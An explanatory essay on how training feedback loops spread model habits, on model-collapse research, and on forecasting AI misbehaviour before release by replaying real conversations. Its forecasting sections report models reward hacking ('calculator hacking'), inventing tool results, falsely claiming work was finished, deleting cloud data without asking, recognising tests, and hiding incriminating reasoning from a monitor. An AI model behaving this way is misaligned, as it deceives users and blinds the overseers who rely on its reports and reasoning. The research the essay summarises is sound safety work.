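The prompt explained part of this, but mentions of goblins also seemed to increase from one model to the next, so OpenAI suspected the training. It had used a reward signal to teach the model the Nerdy personality. Staff used Codex, the company's coding agent, to compare answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that contained neither. The Nerdy reward tended to score answers with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets they audited. As with Composer's broken tool calls, the designers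 had unintentionally rewarded the behavior.

That reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was on, yet a third of the mentions of goblins came from answers given without it. OpenAI therefore tracked how often the words appeared during training, with and without the prompt, and found that both rates rose by nearly the same proportion. If the share of answers mentioning goblins had risen from 1% to 3% with the prompt, for example, it would have risen from perhaps 0.01% to 0.03% without it. The same weights produce both kinds of answer, so a habit learned under one prompt can appear under another.

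The feedback loop begins when a laboratory reuses a model's answers as training data. OpenAI searched the supervised fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples that mentioned goblins and gremlins. Mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons were part of the same habit, while most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

A slight preference is enough to spread a habit in this way. Suppose that 1% of a model's answers contain a goblin. For each prompt, the laboratory generates two answers and keeps the one with the higher score, and the next version imitates the kept answers exactly. Suppose also that an answer with a goblin beats one without it 60% of the time. If p is the current share of answers with a goblin, the share among the kept answers is

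p² + 2p(1 − p) × 0.6 = 1.2p − 0.2p².

While goblins are rare, their share grows by about 20% a round, reaching 2.5% after five rounds and 5.9% after ten. If the goblin answer always won, the share would be 27.5% after five rounds. These numbers are invented, and OpenAI has not published how strong the preference was or how often it reused the answers.

### Which links OpenAI measured

| Link | OpenAI's evidence | Status |
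|---|---|---|
| Nerdy answers contain far more goblins | Counts from live use | Measured |
| The Nerdy reward favours creature words | Scores for answers to the same tasks | Measured |
| The habit spread from Nerdy answers to others | Both rates rose together during training | Inferred from a measured pattern |
| Creature words entered the fine-tuning data | A search of GPT-5.5's data | Measured |
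| The reused answers strengthened the habit | No direct test reported | Inferred |

The last row is the feedback loop. To measure it, OpenAI would have to train two copies of a model, one with the reused answers and one without them, and count how often each mentions creatures. The company reports no such comparison. Its explanation is plausible, because fine-tuning trains a model to imitate the examples it is given, but the reward alone may have caused most of the rise.

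OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and GPT-5.4 Thinking then mentioned goblins less often. This removed the setting that led the model to use such words but did not change the model's weights. For later training, OpenAI removed the reward signal that favoured goblins and filtered out examples containing creature words.

These fixes came too late for GPT-5.5, whose training had started before anyone found the cause. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, but it used the words even more than GPT-5.4 had. Employees noticed this as soon as they tested the model in Codex, and OpenAI added an instruction not to talk about creatures to the prompt that Codex sends with each request. It also published a command that removes the instruction, for users who like the goblin references. Correcting the data helps only models that have not yet trained on it, so a team that finds a loop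 needs to check which later versions are already in training.

### A habit alone does not prove a loop

Without the audit of rewards and training data, the 175% rise would have shown only that a word had become more common. A new system prompt or a change in what people asked about could have caused that.

A second habit, from 2026, is the compressed English of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and similar tools. People who work with coding agents call it "Claudish", and it relies on expressions such as "load-bearing" and "gated on". In the University of Waterloo's *Q and A with the Experts*, the computer scientist Yuntian Deng explains that the terms come from existing technical fields. Claude is distinctive in how often it uses them and how tightly it packs them together. Deng, who built a translator for the style, does not name a cause in training.

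Anthropic may have caused this by rewarding short answers, writing its fine-tuning examples in this style, or reusing earlier models' answers as OpenAI did. Only the last would be a feedback loop. Telling these causes apart would require giving successive versions the same prompts, checking whether any reward favours the expressions, and looking for model-written text in the training data. Comparing models trained with and without that text would settle the question, but this comparison is missing from the goblin case.

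Claudish could also create a feedback loop without any decision by Anthropic. Deng has caught himself describing things as "byte-identical" and has noticed others in the technology industry picking up such expressions. If they write this way on public websites, later models may learn the style from human-written text.

### Model collapse

The best-known fear about the web route is model collapse. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov et al., 2024) defines it as a degenerative process over generations of models that learn from their predecessors' output. In early collapse, a model loses the rare cases in the tails of the original data. In late collapse, its output has little variety and bears little resemblance to what people wrote.

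They name three sources of error. A model may be too simple to represent the data, and training may fail to find the best version of it. The main source, however, is that every generation learns from a limited sample. Take a word that occurs once in a text of a million words. A model that has learned every word's frequency perfectly now writes a new text of a million words. The chance that the rare word is missing from it is

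(1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 37%.

If a word is missing from the text a model generates, a new model trained only on that text can never produce it. A word that occurred ten times in the previous training text has only about a 0.005% chance of vanishing in one round of generation and retraining. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024) proved in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* that the number of rounds before a word disappears grows roughly in proportion to how often it occurred in the original text.

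Variety shrinks when a bell curve is repeatedly refitted to its own samples. Suppose the first curve has a variance of 1, and in each round 100 numbers are drawn from the current curve and a new curve is fitted to them. The new curve's variance is measured around the average of those 100 numbers rather than the centre of the previous curve, so on average it is 1% smaller than the previous curve's variance. The expected variance after k rounds is therefore 0.99^k, which is about 90% of the original after ten rounds and 37% after 100.

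Statisticians can correct this error by dividing by 99 instead of 100 when they calculate the variance. The average variance over many runs then stays at 1, but the variance in a typical run still shrinks. Similarly, if a quantity is equally likely to rise or fall by half at each step, its average never changes, but one rise and one fall multiply it by 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. With the corrected bell curve, the median variance after 100 rounds is about 36% of the original, and a few runs with very large variances keep the average at 1. Shumailov and colleagues used the corrected version and proved that the variance of each run eventually goes to zero. According to Suresh and colleagues, this takes roughly as many rounds as there are samples in a round, so collapse is slow when samples are large. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) argues for judging collapse by single runs, since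 a developer trains one series of models and never sees the average of many.

Shumailov and colleagues also tested OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta. They fine-tuned it on Wikipedia articles, had it write a dataset of the same size, fine-tuned the next generation on that, and repeated the process. When they kept no original text, the models got worse but still learned much of the task. Some output was very poor, and by the ninth generation a model continued a passage about medieval church towers with a list of jackrabbits with tails of various colours. When they included a random 10% of the original data in each round, the models became only slightly worse.

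### What happens if the original data stay

In most of these experiments, each generation's text replaced the text before it, whereas old web pages mostly stay when new ones appear. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) compared what happens when new text replaces the earlier data and when it is added to them.

For linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship to noisy data, they calculated the error exactly. If each round replaces the data, every round adds the same amount of error, so the error after n rounds is n times that of the first. If the data accumulate, round i supplies only 1/i of the training set. Its noise moves the model by 1/i as much, and the squared error it adds is 1/i² as large. The total after n rounds, relative to the first, is

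1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²,

which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. They also considered a middle course, in which each round discards the old data but generates a larger synthetic set, as large as the accumulated one would have been. The terms are then 1/i, and their sum grows slowly without limit.

| Rounds | Replace | Replace with ever larger sets | Accumulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
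| 2 | 2 | 1.50 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.93 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.19 | 1.63 |

The middle column shows that quantity alone does not provide the protection. The original data have to stay in the training set.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues found the same pattern in language models with 9 to 125 million parameters trained on short children's stories. Replacing the stories with the model's output raised the error on test stories from round to round, while adding the output to the existing stories kept the error level or lowered it. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the "original" stories, so no human text was involved. For models trained on pictures of faces, the error rose slowly even when the data accumulated. The generated faces still differed in major features such as gender, but glasses and accessories seemed to disappear, and a bound on the average error does not rule out such losses.

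### The dispute since then

Much of the disagreement comes from differing definitions of "collapse". Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, read 28 papers and found eight definitions, some of which conflict. In one case, the error of an image generator doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. The researchers who ran the experiment counted this as collapse because the error had risen. Gerstgrasser and colleagues, who counted only an error that grows without limit, concluded from the same graph that collapse had been avoided. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (December 2025) still found no general definition in the field.

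Schaeffer and colleagues consider the catastrophic version unlikely, since developers do not delete the internet after each model and their datasets are growing and improving. They note that even in the OPT-125m experiment, the error rose at first and then settled between 12.5% and 50% above the first model's. But they expect future models to lose rare kinds of data, and they don't know how much or how fast. Schaeffer also co-wrote the paper on accumulating data, so the two opinions are not independent.

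*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) is more pessimistic. In its linear model, even a small share of low-quality synthetic data eventually stops further data from reducing the error, unless the developer discards nearly all of the synthetic data. This is compatible with Gerstgrasser's bound, because an error can stop falling while staying below a fixed limit. A company spending heavily on more data would still care that the error had stopped falling.

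Later theory has made the conditions more precise. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that accumulating data can prevent collapse under standard assumptions, even as the share of real data shrinks towards zero. It also constructs artificial cases outside those assumptions where collapse happens arbitrarily fast. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) shows that, in a network of models that learn from one another, a model can train entirely on synthetic data without collapsing if the model supplying its data learns only from stable sources. The risk therefore depends on whether unstable output can reach the model, which the register of loops helps to determine.

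As late as August 2026, *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) stated that even a small proportion of synthetic data can cause collapse and that researchers generally consider it irreversible. The claim of irreversibility applies to a chain of models whose makers discarded the original data, but a company that kept the data can retrain from the start.

Schaeffer's forecast seems better for large models trained on the web. The pessimistic experiments are closer to the case of a small team that retrains a specialised model only on recent records, because the new text then replaces the old.

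### Medical notes

Language models now draft clinical notes in hospitals, the drafts stay in patients' records, and later models may train on those records. He, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability*, simulated this process over four rounds. They started each round from the same pretrained model and fine-tuned it only on the previous round's output, so any decline had to come from the data.

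In one test with 790 clinical notes, the number of different medical terms fell from 656 in the real notes to 222 in the fourth synthetic set. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text, rose from 17 to 787 on real notes. In another test, models trained on their predecessors' reports wrote reports on real chest X-rays. The share of reports that stated "no acute findings" despite a serious abnormality rose from 13.3% to 40.3%.

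The usual checks could miss this. In a further experiment with X-ray reports, the last model had a nearly perfect perplexity of 1.08 on its own text, but 211.5 on real reports. A hospital that built its test set from recent machine-written reports would see only a score like the first. Counting distinct words can also mislead. When the researchers used a larger model on notes about glaucoma patients, the vocabulary more than tripled, from 11,195 words to 37,456, because irrelevant words were added, while terms for the types of glaucoma became 78.5% rarer.

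Two physicians edited 100 generated discharge summaries until they were acceptable. They rewrote 57% of the text from the first model, which had trained on real summaries, and 88% from the third and fourth models. If a hospital's doctors edited this thoroughly, most of the text in its records would be their own, so the loop would not be closed as it was in the simulation. He et al. worry that busy doctors will edit less thoroughly, because the later summaries still read fluently.

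They then added real reports to every round:

| Real share of the training data | Perplexity on real reports after four rounds |
|---|---|
| 0% | 211.5 |
| 25% | 8.2 |
| 50% | 6.8 |
| 75% | 6.2 |

The first model's perplexity was about 5.4, so by this measure, making 25% of the training data real prevented most of the damage. Generating five times as many synthetic reports raised perplexity to 346.6. Even with 25% real data, the models' reports used only 43 different words, compared with thousands in real reports. The count rose to 93 when the researchers selected the synthetic reports that most resembled real ones and favoured unusual real reports.

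He and colleagues acknowledge that their loop is accelerated and that contamination in hospitals may be more gradual. Some of their figures are also inconsistent. For example, a combined safety score falls by 55% in one place and 70% in another. The study is good evidence that rare findings disappear first and that fluent text hides the loss, but it does not show how quickly this would happen in a hospital that keeps its old records.

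### When bias grows and when it stays stable

Whether a feedback loop magnifies a bias depends partly on how the model picks its outputs. *Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2023) uses the example of photographs of female health workers whose job is impossible to tell from the picture. In the training data, 67% are tagged "nurse" and the rest "doctor". A model that always gives the most probable answer tags every new picture "nurse". If these new pictures double the size of the dataset, 83% of it is then tagged "nurse". A model that instead samples its answers, choosing "nurse" two times in three, is wrong more often about individual women but keeps the proportion at 67%.

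They turned this into a bound. Suppose that people label m new examples in each round and the model labels k. Let δ be the most by which a model's bias can differ from that of its training data. The total growth in bias then never exceeds

δ × (m + k)/m,

however many rounds follow. With δ at one percentage point, the limit is 2 points if the model labels half of the new data and 5 points if it labels 80%.

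In the experiments, an image classifier trained on data that overrepresented dogs stayed stable. With 80% of new labels coming from the model, the share of pictures it labeled as dogs rose by only 0.8 points over 90 rounds, and its accuracy improved because it had more data. A model that described people's activities became more biased. For activities in which 70% of the people were women, the first version already predicted "female" 90% of the time. With δ at 20 points, the bound is too loose to be useful, and the rate of "female" predictions reached 97% within 16 rounds. Over the same period, predictions for activities with mostly men shifted toward "male".

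For text, Taori and Hashimoto compared sampling with beam search, a method that looks for the most probable continuation. They used the number of quotation marks as a sign of repetitive writing. Over the rounds, the average per output rose from 0.4 to 0.6 with sampling and from 2.5 to 5.7 with beam search. When they deliberately overfit the beam-search model, so that it followed its training examples very closely, the final average fell to 0.8. But the text became less coherent, and the model repeated more of its training data word for word.

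Shumailov and colleagues generated their text with beam search, which may have caused some of the repetition they saw. Laboratories that reuse their models' answers rarely sample them at random, because they want to keep the best ones. The stability result does not cover data selected by a reward, and this kind of selection is how mentions of goblins became more common.

The bound also assumes that human data keep the same bias over time and that the model's share of new data is constant. Neither assumption is likely to hold for web data collected since ChatGPT's release.

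### Fairness over generations

In *Fairness Feedback Loops*, Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot (2024) studied how different groups of people are affected when models learn from other models' outputs. They trained sequences of image generators and classifiers, each learning from the pictures or labels produced by the one before. On a dataset of celebrity faces, accuracy fell by 15%, and the share of generated pictures showing the group the study treats as marginalised fell to 0%.

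It was hard to predict which class would take over. Generated handwritten digits ended up looking like an 8, or like all the digits on top of each other, and whichever class that shape belonged to came to dominate. In the face data, the class that came to dominate was not the most common one in the original labels. A team therefore cannot assume that the largest class at the start will be the largest at the end.

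Wyllie and colleagues also scored each classifier against the previous classifier's labels and on the original data. By the first measure, accuracy was close to 100% and the fairness gap was close to zero, even as performance on the original data declined.

Mixing in an equal amount of real data slowed the decline considerably. Choosing each training batch so that groups and labels were more evenly represented also reduced unfairness on most of the datasets. It didn't on one with seven racial groups, because the generator produced too few usable pictures of six of them for rebalancing to work.

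### Defences and their limits

Records of origin work best when a laboratory or company generates the text itself. For every reused answer, the record should state which model version wrote it, under which system prompt, which score selected it and whether a person edited it. If a version later proves faulty, the team can then remove all of its answers, including those a keyword search would miss. The shop that sells coffee machines could do this with one extra column in its table of chats. A similar proposal by He and colleagues would have hospitals tag machine-written notes. Most text on the web has no such record, and Shumailov and colleagues considered it unclear how anyone could track its origin at scale. They suggested that the companies involved share information.

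A watermark records in the text itself that a model produced it. This is useful for a translation system that learns from web pages in two languages, because those pages will eventually include its own translations. In 2011, Venugopal and colleagues at Google described a method that chooses, among several nearly equal translations, one that fits a hidden statistical pattern. Google could later test web pages for the pattern and exclude those that had it from the training data. Taori and Hashimoto cite this work as an early encounter with the problem.

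They also recommend a newer kind of watermark, which Kirchenbauer and colleagues proposed in 2023. As the model writes, a secret rule divides the possible next words into two lists, and the model slightly favours one of them. Suppose that ordinary text takes half of its words from the favoured list and watermarked text takes 70%. A watermarked passage of 200 words would then have 140 favoured words, where chance would give about 100 with a typical deviation of 7, so the excess is very unlikely to be luck. A passage of 20 words would have 14, where chance would give about 10 with a typical deviation of just over 2, so the excess could easily be luck.

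Watermarks are therefore harder to detect in short posts, and also in reworded text, because rewording replaces the marked words. They help only people who can test for them, and only with text from models that use them. They also won't flag text written by a programmer who has learned to write like Claude.

Without a record or a watermark, a developer has to guess from the text whether a model wrote it. *SynthSentry* (2026) notes that studies of collapse show how it happens but give no procedure for deciding what to remove from an unlabelled collection. Even a good detector becomes less useful as machine text spreads. Suppose it catches 95% of machine-written pages and wrongly flags 2% of human ones. If 20% of 1,000 pages are machine-written, 10 of them remain alongside 784 human pages, making up about 1% of what is left. If 80% are machine-written, 40 remain alongside 196 human pages, or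 about 17%. The human pages it discards may also be the unusual ones that the collection most needs.

Filtering out every example that mentions a goblin may not remove the whole habit. Xie and Hu describe experiments on what researchers call subliminal learning. A model that preferred owls generated data unrelated to owls, and a second model trained on that data acquired the same preference, even after the researchers had filtered the data. This happened only when both models came from the same starting model, but that may well be the case when a laboratory reuses its own models' answers.

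The most reliable defence is to keep a protected store of human data and include it in every round of training. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the leading laboratories already have one, because they collected the web before machine text was common. Shumailov and colleagues see an advantage for developers who started first. A newcomer can no longer do this, although it can pay people to write new text.

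No experiment has established a share of human data that is safe in general. A tenth was enough to limit the damage in the Wikipedia experiment, while He and colleagues got the most consistent protection at three quarters. Stored text also goes out of date. An archive from 2022 has nothing on later medicines, laws or products, so its owner has to keep adding text that people wrote without a model's help, which is becoming harder to find. This is easier for the coffee-machine shop, which can keep the answers its staff wrote before the assistant arrived and ask them to write a few dozen new ones whenever it starts selling a new machine.

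## Forecasting an update's effects before release

To decide whether to release a new version of a model, a team usually runs it on fixed sets of prompts and scores the answers. Such tests gave little warning of the flattery in the GPT-4o update of April 2025. OpenAI has since developed a way to forecast how often a new model will misbehave in use, and has published the method's successes and failures.

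### Why ordinary tests predict use poorly

A fixed test finds only the faults its writer had in mind. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy in April 2025, and presumably no laboratory had a test for mentions of goblins.

Test prompts also differ from what people normally type. For its system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models, OpenAI uses Challenging Prompts, a set of real conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues compared results on this set with real use. GPT-5 gave unacceptable answers to 1.8% of the prompts about violent wrongdoing and GPT-5.1 to 4.1%, which pointed to an increase after release. The rate in real use instead fell from 35.2 cases per 100,000 replies with GPT-5 to 19.7 with GPT-5.1. Prompts chosen because earlier models failed on them can show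 whether those failures have been fixed, but a new model may fail in other ways.

Models can often recognise a test and may behave differently when they do. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 complete records of conversations and asked it to separate tests from real use. It labelled at least 98.9% of the records from each group of ordinary tests as tests, but only 5.4% of those from real use. It seemed to rely mainly on format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py.

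A model may recognise a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness*, by the think tank IAPS, cites British government tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified tests 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. Even with a good measure of recognition, developers are unsure how to correct their results. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic examined the internal activity of Claude Mythos 5.2 and concluded that awareness of a test had shaped a choice in 43% of its audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. Cheema complains that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much the behaviour changed or in which direction.

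### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) introduced a method that replaces invented prompts with recent conversations. It has five steps.

1. Take a random sample of conversations with the current model, and cut each one off after one of the user's messages.
2. Have the candidate model write the next reply, in place of the one that the user received.
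3. Use software to search the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. Write grading instructions for every kind of misbehaviour on the list and freeze them. The share of replies that a grading model flags is the forecast.
5. After the release, apply the same instructions to real conversations with the new model and compare the results with the forecast.

Suppose that in 12 of 100,000 replayed conversations, the candidate model falsely tells the user that it is working on something in the background. The forecast is then 12 per 100,000. The team has to keep the grader's instructions the same after the release, because a stricter grader could make a correct forecast look wrong.

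Williams and colleagues tested the method on about 1.3 million conversations with GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, from August 2025 to March 2026. Of the 20 categories they tracked, 11 concerned unacceptable content, such as harassment, and 9 mostly concerned dishonest or evasive conduct, such as inventing a tool's results. The conversations came from ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The researchers excluded temporary chats, business accounts, coding tools and conversations with attached files, so the results apply best to ordinary chat.

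Only the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were blind, and those for the earlier models were retrospective. The team registered a first set of GPT-5.4 forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release, then improved the simulation and registered a second set on 20 April, before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes. After seeing the outcomes, the team corrected two errors in the comparison figures, and both corrections made its method look worse.

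### How accurate the forecasts were

For a release decision, it is most useful to know whether a problem will become more or less common. Across three releases, the real rate of some type of unacceptable content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the direction of change correctly in 12 of them, and Challenging Prompts did so in seven.

The gap is partly due to ties. Three of the six misses for Challenging Prompts concerned extremist content, where the test found no failures by any model and so predicted no change. Without those three cases, the simulation was right nine times out of ten and Challenging Prompts seven, which is a smaller lead based on very little data. Neither did much better than a coin toss in the 14 cases with smaller changes, where the simulation was right eight times and Challenging Prompts nine.

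Forecasting the rate itself is harder. The median error was a factor of 1.5, which OpenAI illustrates with a real rate of 10 per 100,000 and a forecast of 15 or 6.67. The forecasts for GPT-5.4 included some very good ones and some very bad ones:

| Behaviour (cases per 100,000 replies) | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing a tool's results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
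| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Stating facts that its own reasoning treats as untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The first row shows what the method can do. Misbehaviour involving tools tripled, and the simulation predicted this almost exactly.

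Overall, however, the forecasts were no better than assuming that every rate would stay the same as with GPT-5.2. They were closer to the actual rate in 11 of the 20 categories, but their average score on the test that Williams and colleagues had registered was slightly worse. The forecasts were closer in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the other nine. This is somewhat encouraging because large changes matter most, but nobody knows before a release which rates will change that much.

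The forecast was least accurate for calculator hacking, a form of reward hacking first seen in GPT-5.1, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator and behaves as though it had searched for something. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Assuming that GPT-5.2's rate of 11.0 would continue would have been off by a factor of three. The forecast also predicted a fall when the rate rose, so a team relying on it would have thought the problem nearly solved.

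To find out where such errors came from, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. A perfect simulation would reproduce the real rates, apart from chance variation, so any larger gap must come from the simulation itself. Most of the largest errors did. The researchers suspect the main cause was software that generated replies somewhat differently from the live product, and they have since changed it. If they are right, this was an ordinary engineering fault, which is easier to fix than errors caused by changes in how people use the model.

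### Later releases and coding agents

OpenAI now includes these forecasts in its system cards. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) compares a simulation of the new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, with a simulation of GPT-5.5 rather than with GPT-5.5's real rates, which cancels some errors. For example, if the simulation misses half of all cases for both models, a real increase from 20 to 30 appears as an increase from 10 to 15, which is still 50%.

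On this basis, OpenAI expected unacceptable sexual content to rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, and poor responses on mental health to fall from 0.03% to 0.02%. It also expected about 30% fewer false claims that work was finished. OpenAI counted a change as significant if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 10% of the time, and it did not correct for testing many categories. If 20 categories were tested and none had really changed, about two would still count as significant.

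The fifth step has already failed once. OpenAI published forecasts for GPT-5.5 but then changed the simulation too much to compare them fairly with the real rates. The company says it will prioritize making such checks possible in future. Any team that improves its tools between releases will have the same problem unless it keeps the old version running long enough to score the old forecast.

Coding agents are harder to replay because they act on things outside the conversation. An agent may make hundreds of tool calls, and letting an unreleased model make them on live systems could cause the damage the forecast is meant to prevent. Williams and colleagues had a second language model simulate the tools' responses, using about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. They gave it the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access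 to network services. A judge saw a real and a simulated continuation and was asked to pick the real one. The judge chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time without these aids and 49.5% of the time with them, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

This kind of simulation predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would show more serious misbehaviour than GPT-5.5, such as deleting cloud data without asking. OpenAI saw an increase of similar size when its employees used the model, which is a success for the method.

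The results for the next major model are harder to interpret. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a replay of 54,218 internal coding tasks, in which Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73. But Astra's written reasoning showed signs of recognising a test in 9.6% of the simulated runs, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from several models. When OpenAI excluded tasks in which either model showed such signs, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. That comparison could still include tasks in which a model recognised the test but its written reasoning didn't show it. The monitor also relies largely on the model's reasoning to detect misbehaviour, and the system card reports that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information there. Some of the drop in flags could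 therefore reflect misbehaviour that the monitor no longer detects.

### Forecasts by outside auditors

Outside researchers can't replay private ChatGPT conversations. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) instead tried WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and agreed to have their chats released.

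The WildChat conversations are old and mostly short, and 3% of those sampled contain only a greeting, but they still worked better than one might expect. In Williams and colleagues' comparison, the average error was a factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent ChatGPT data. WildChat also elicited calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at about the rate seen in real use, even though the behaviour did not exist when people wrote the prompts.

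Sheahan and Carroll found that forecast errors were about 37 times as large for faults connected with tools and longer tasks as for other faults. Outsiders also usually can't read a model's reasoning. Without it, the average forecast was slightly worse, and forecasts of concealed uncertainty were about three times worse. An auditor could therefore use WildChat to check a chatbot for common faults, but should not rely on it for a coding agent.

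Sheahan and Carroll also used 10,000 WildChat prompts to rank 15 models from four laboratories. Eleven of these models were also in an audit that used Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates conversations meant to provoke dangerous behaviour, and the two methods ranked them in almost the same order. This could mean that ordinary chats reveal something about rare, serious faults, or that common faults largely determine the Petri scores. Sheahan and Carroll say they don't know which is right. Their judge, an OpenAI model, may have favoured OpenAI's models, although a second OpenAI judge gave nearly the same order.

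### How rare a fault a sample can find

A replay can only reveal faults that turn up in the sample. If a fault occurs in a share p of replies, the chance that n independent replies contain no case of it is

(1 − p)^n ≈ e^(−pn).

If a fault occurs in a fraction p of replies, the chance that a random sample of n replies contains no faults is about e^(−pn), which is 5% when pn is about 3. If a team checks a million replies and finds no fault, it can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3 per million. A fault that occurs once in ten million replies has about a 10% chance, 1 − e^(−0.1), of appearing in that sample. A service that sends 100 million replies a day would produce that fault about ten times a day.

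| Replies checked, no fault found | Rate is probably below | Chance that a one-in-ten-million fault would have appeared |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 per 1,000 | 0.01% |
| 100,000 | 3 per 100,000 | 1% |
| 1,000,000 | 3 per million | 10% |
| 30,000,000 | 1 per 10 million | 95% |

The first row is the realistic one for the coffee machine shop. If its staff check 1,000 replayed chats and find no false statements about warranties, up to three in every thousand customers might still receive one.

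These limits assume that the grader catches every case. If it catches only half, a million replies with no detected faults are still consistent with a rate of up to 6 per million. Faults that nobody has listed must be more common to be detected, because an audit may miss a single odd reply. Williams and colleagues assumed that their audit would detect any new fault that appeared at least ten times, so with about 700,000 conversations it could rule out new faults only above roughly 2.9 per 100,000 replies. That is nearly seven times the limit for a fault the grader already checks for. The audit found nothing new in GPT-5.4. In a retrospective test on GPT-5.1, it would have found calculator hacking, but this is only one example, and the fault was fairly common.

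Noticing that a fault has become more common takes more data than noticing that it exists. Suppose a fault occurs 5 times per 100,000 replies with the old model and 10 times with the new one, and a team replays 200,000 conversations with each. The team would expect 10 cases from the old model and 20 from the new one. Chance alone typically moves the difference between these counts by about √(10 + 20) ≈ 5.5, so the team would often fail to recognise that the rate had doubled.

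To find rarer faults, Williams and colleagues suggest that future versions sample risky conversations more heavily and correct for this afterwards. If a fault can occur only in the 1% of conversations that concern medication, a team learns as much about it from replaying a million of those as from replaying 100 million conversations chosen at random. But the team has to know where the fault can occur, and one advantage of random sampling is that it doesn't require this knowledge.

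### What changes after release

Every conversation in the sample contains the old model's replies and users' responses to them, and the sample includes only people who were still using that model. The simulation stops after a single new reply, so the forecast leaves out both users' adaptation to the new model and the next round of training. In the notation of performative prediction, the forecast tests the new model on D(θ_old), the data that appear while the old model is in use, but after the release the data come from D(θ_new).

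A small example shows why this matters. Suppose that 10% of a chatbot's conversations are about personal troubles, and that it encourages unhealthy reliance in 1% of its replies there and 0.1% elsewhere. The overall rate is 0.19%. A new version halves the rate in personal conversations and leaves the other rate unchanged, so a replay forecasts

0.1 × 0.5% + 0.9 × 0.1% = 0.14%.

But the new version is also pleasanter to confide in, and within a few months 30% of conversations are personal. The real rate is then

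0.3 × 0.5% + 0.7 × 0.1% = 0.22%.

The new version is at least as safe as the old one in every kind of conversation, but the fault still becomes more common because the model has changed what people talk to it about.

Williams and colleagues measured the effect of changed prompts by having GPT-5.4 reply to conversations from GPT-5.2's period and from GPT-5.4's own period. Both sets used the same simulation, so any difference had to come from the prompts or from chance. The largest error from changed prompts was a factor of about 2.5, much smaller than the errors caused by the simulation itself. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns instead of one made no meaningful difference to the forecasts.

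This is useful evidence that prompts did not change much between two similar models over a short period, but it is not conclusive. The researchers collected GPT-5.4's conversations in the second and third weeks after its release, when few people would have formed new habits. They also warn against applying the result to a model with very different capabilities from the last one. A factor of 2.5 is also large enough to matter. In the example above, the real rate was only 1.6 times the forecast, but that was enough to turn an expected improvement into a deterioration.

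Small errors can also compound over several updates. If each release attracts slightly more of the conversations that cause a fault, so that every forecast is too low by a factor of 1.2, the fault rate after five releases is about 2.5 times what the first team would have expected from the same improvements. Each forecast would still look good when checked, because it starts from the conversations the previous release produced.

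Williams and colleagues found that, for a typical category, the real rate varied more from week to week within one model's deployment than between one model and the next. They can't tell how much of this variation came from users, because OpenAI also changed system prompts and other settings during those weeks. They suggest sampling only the most recent conversations, which brings the forecast closer to current use but still can't include users' reactions to a model that nobody has used yet.

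A replay does not measure the effects of the next round of training. It could have counted the goblins in GPT-5.4's answers if anyone had requested that count, but it would not have shown those answers entering the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. A replay of the GPT-4o update might have detected flattery if it had included a grader for it, but it could not have predicted how many users would give flattering answers a thumbs-up, or what a model trained on those ratings would do.

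### Simulated users

Forecasting more than one of a model's replies requires simulating the user's responses in between. OpenAI does this in its tests on mental health, self-harm and emotional reliance. The simulated user responds to what the model writes, so the conversation can go in a direction that no recorded conversation took. The grader checks all of the model's replies, not only the last.

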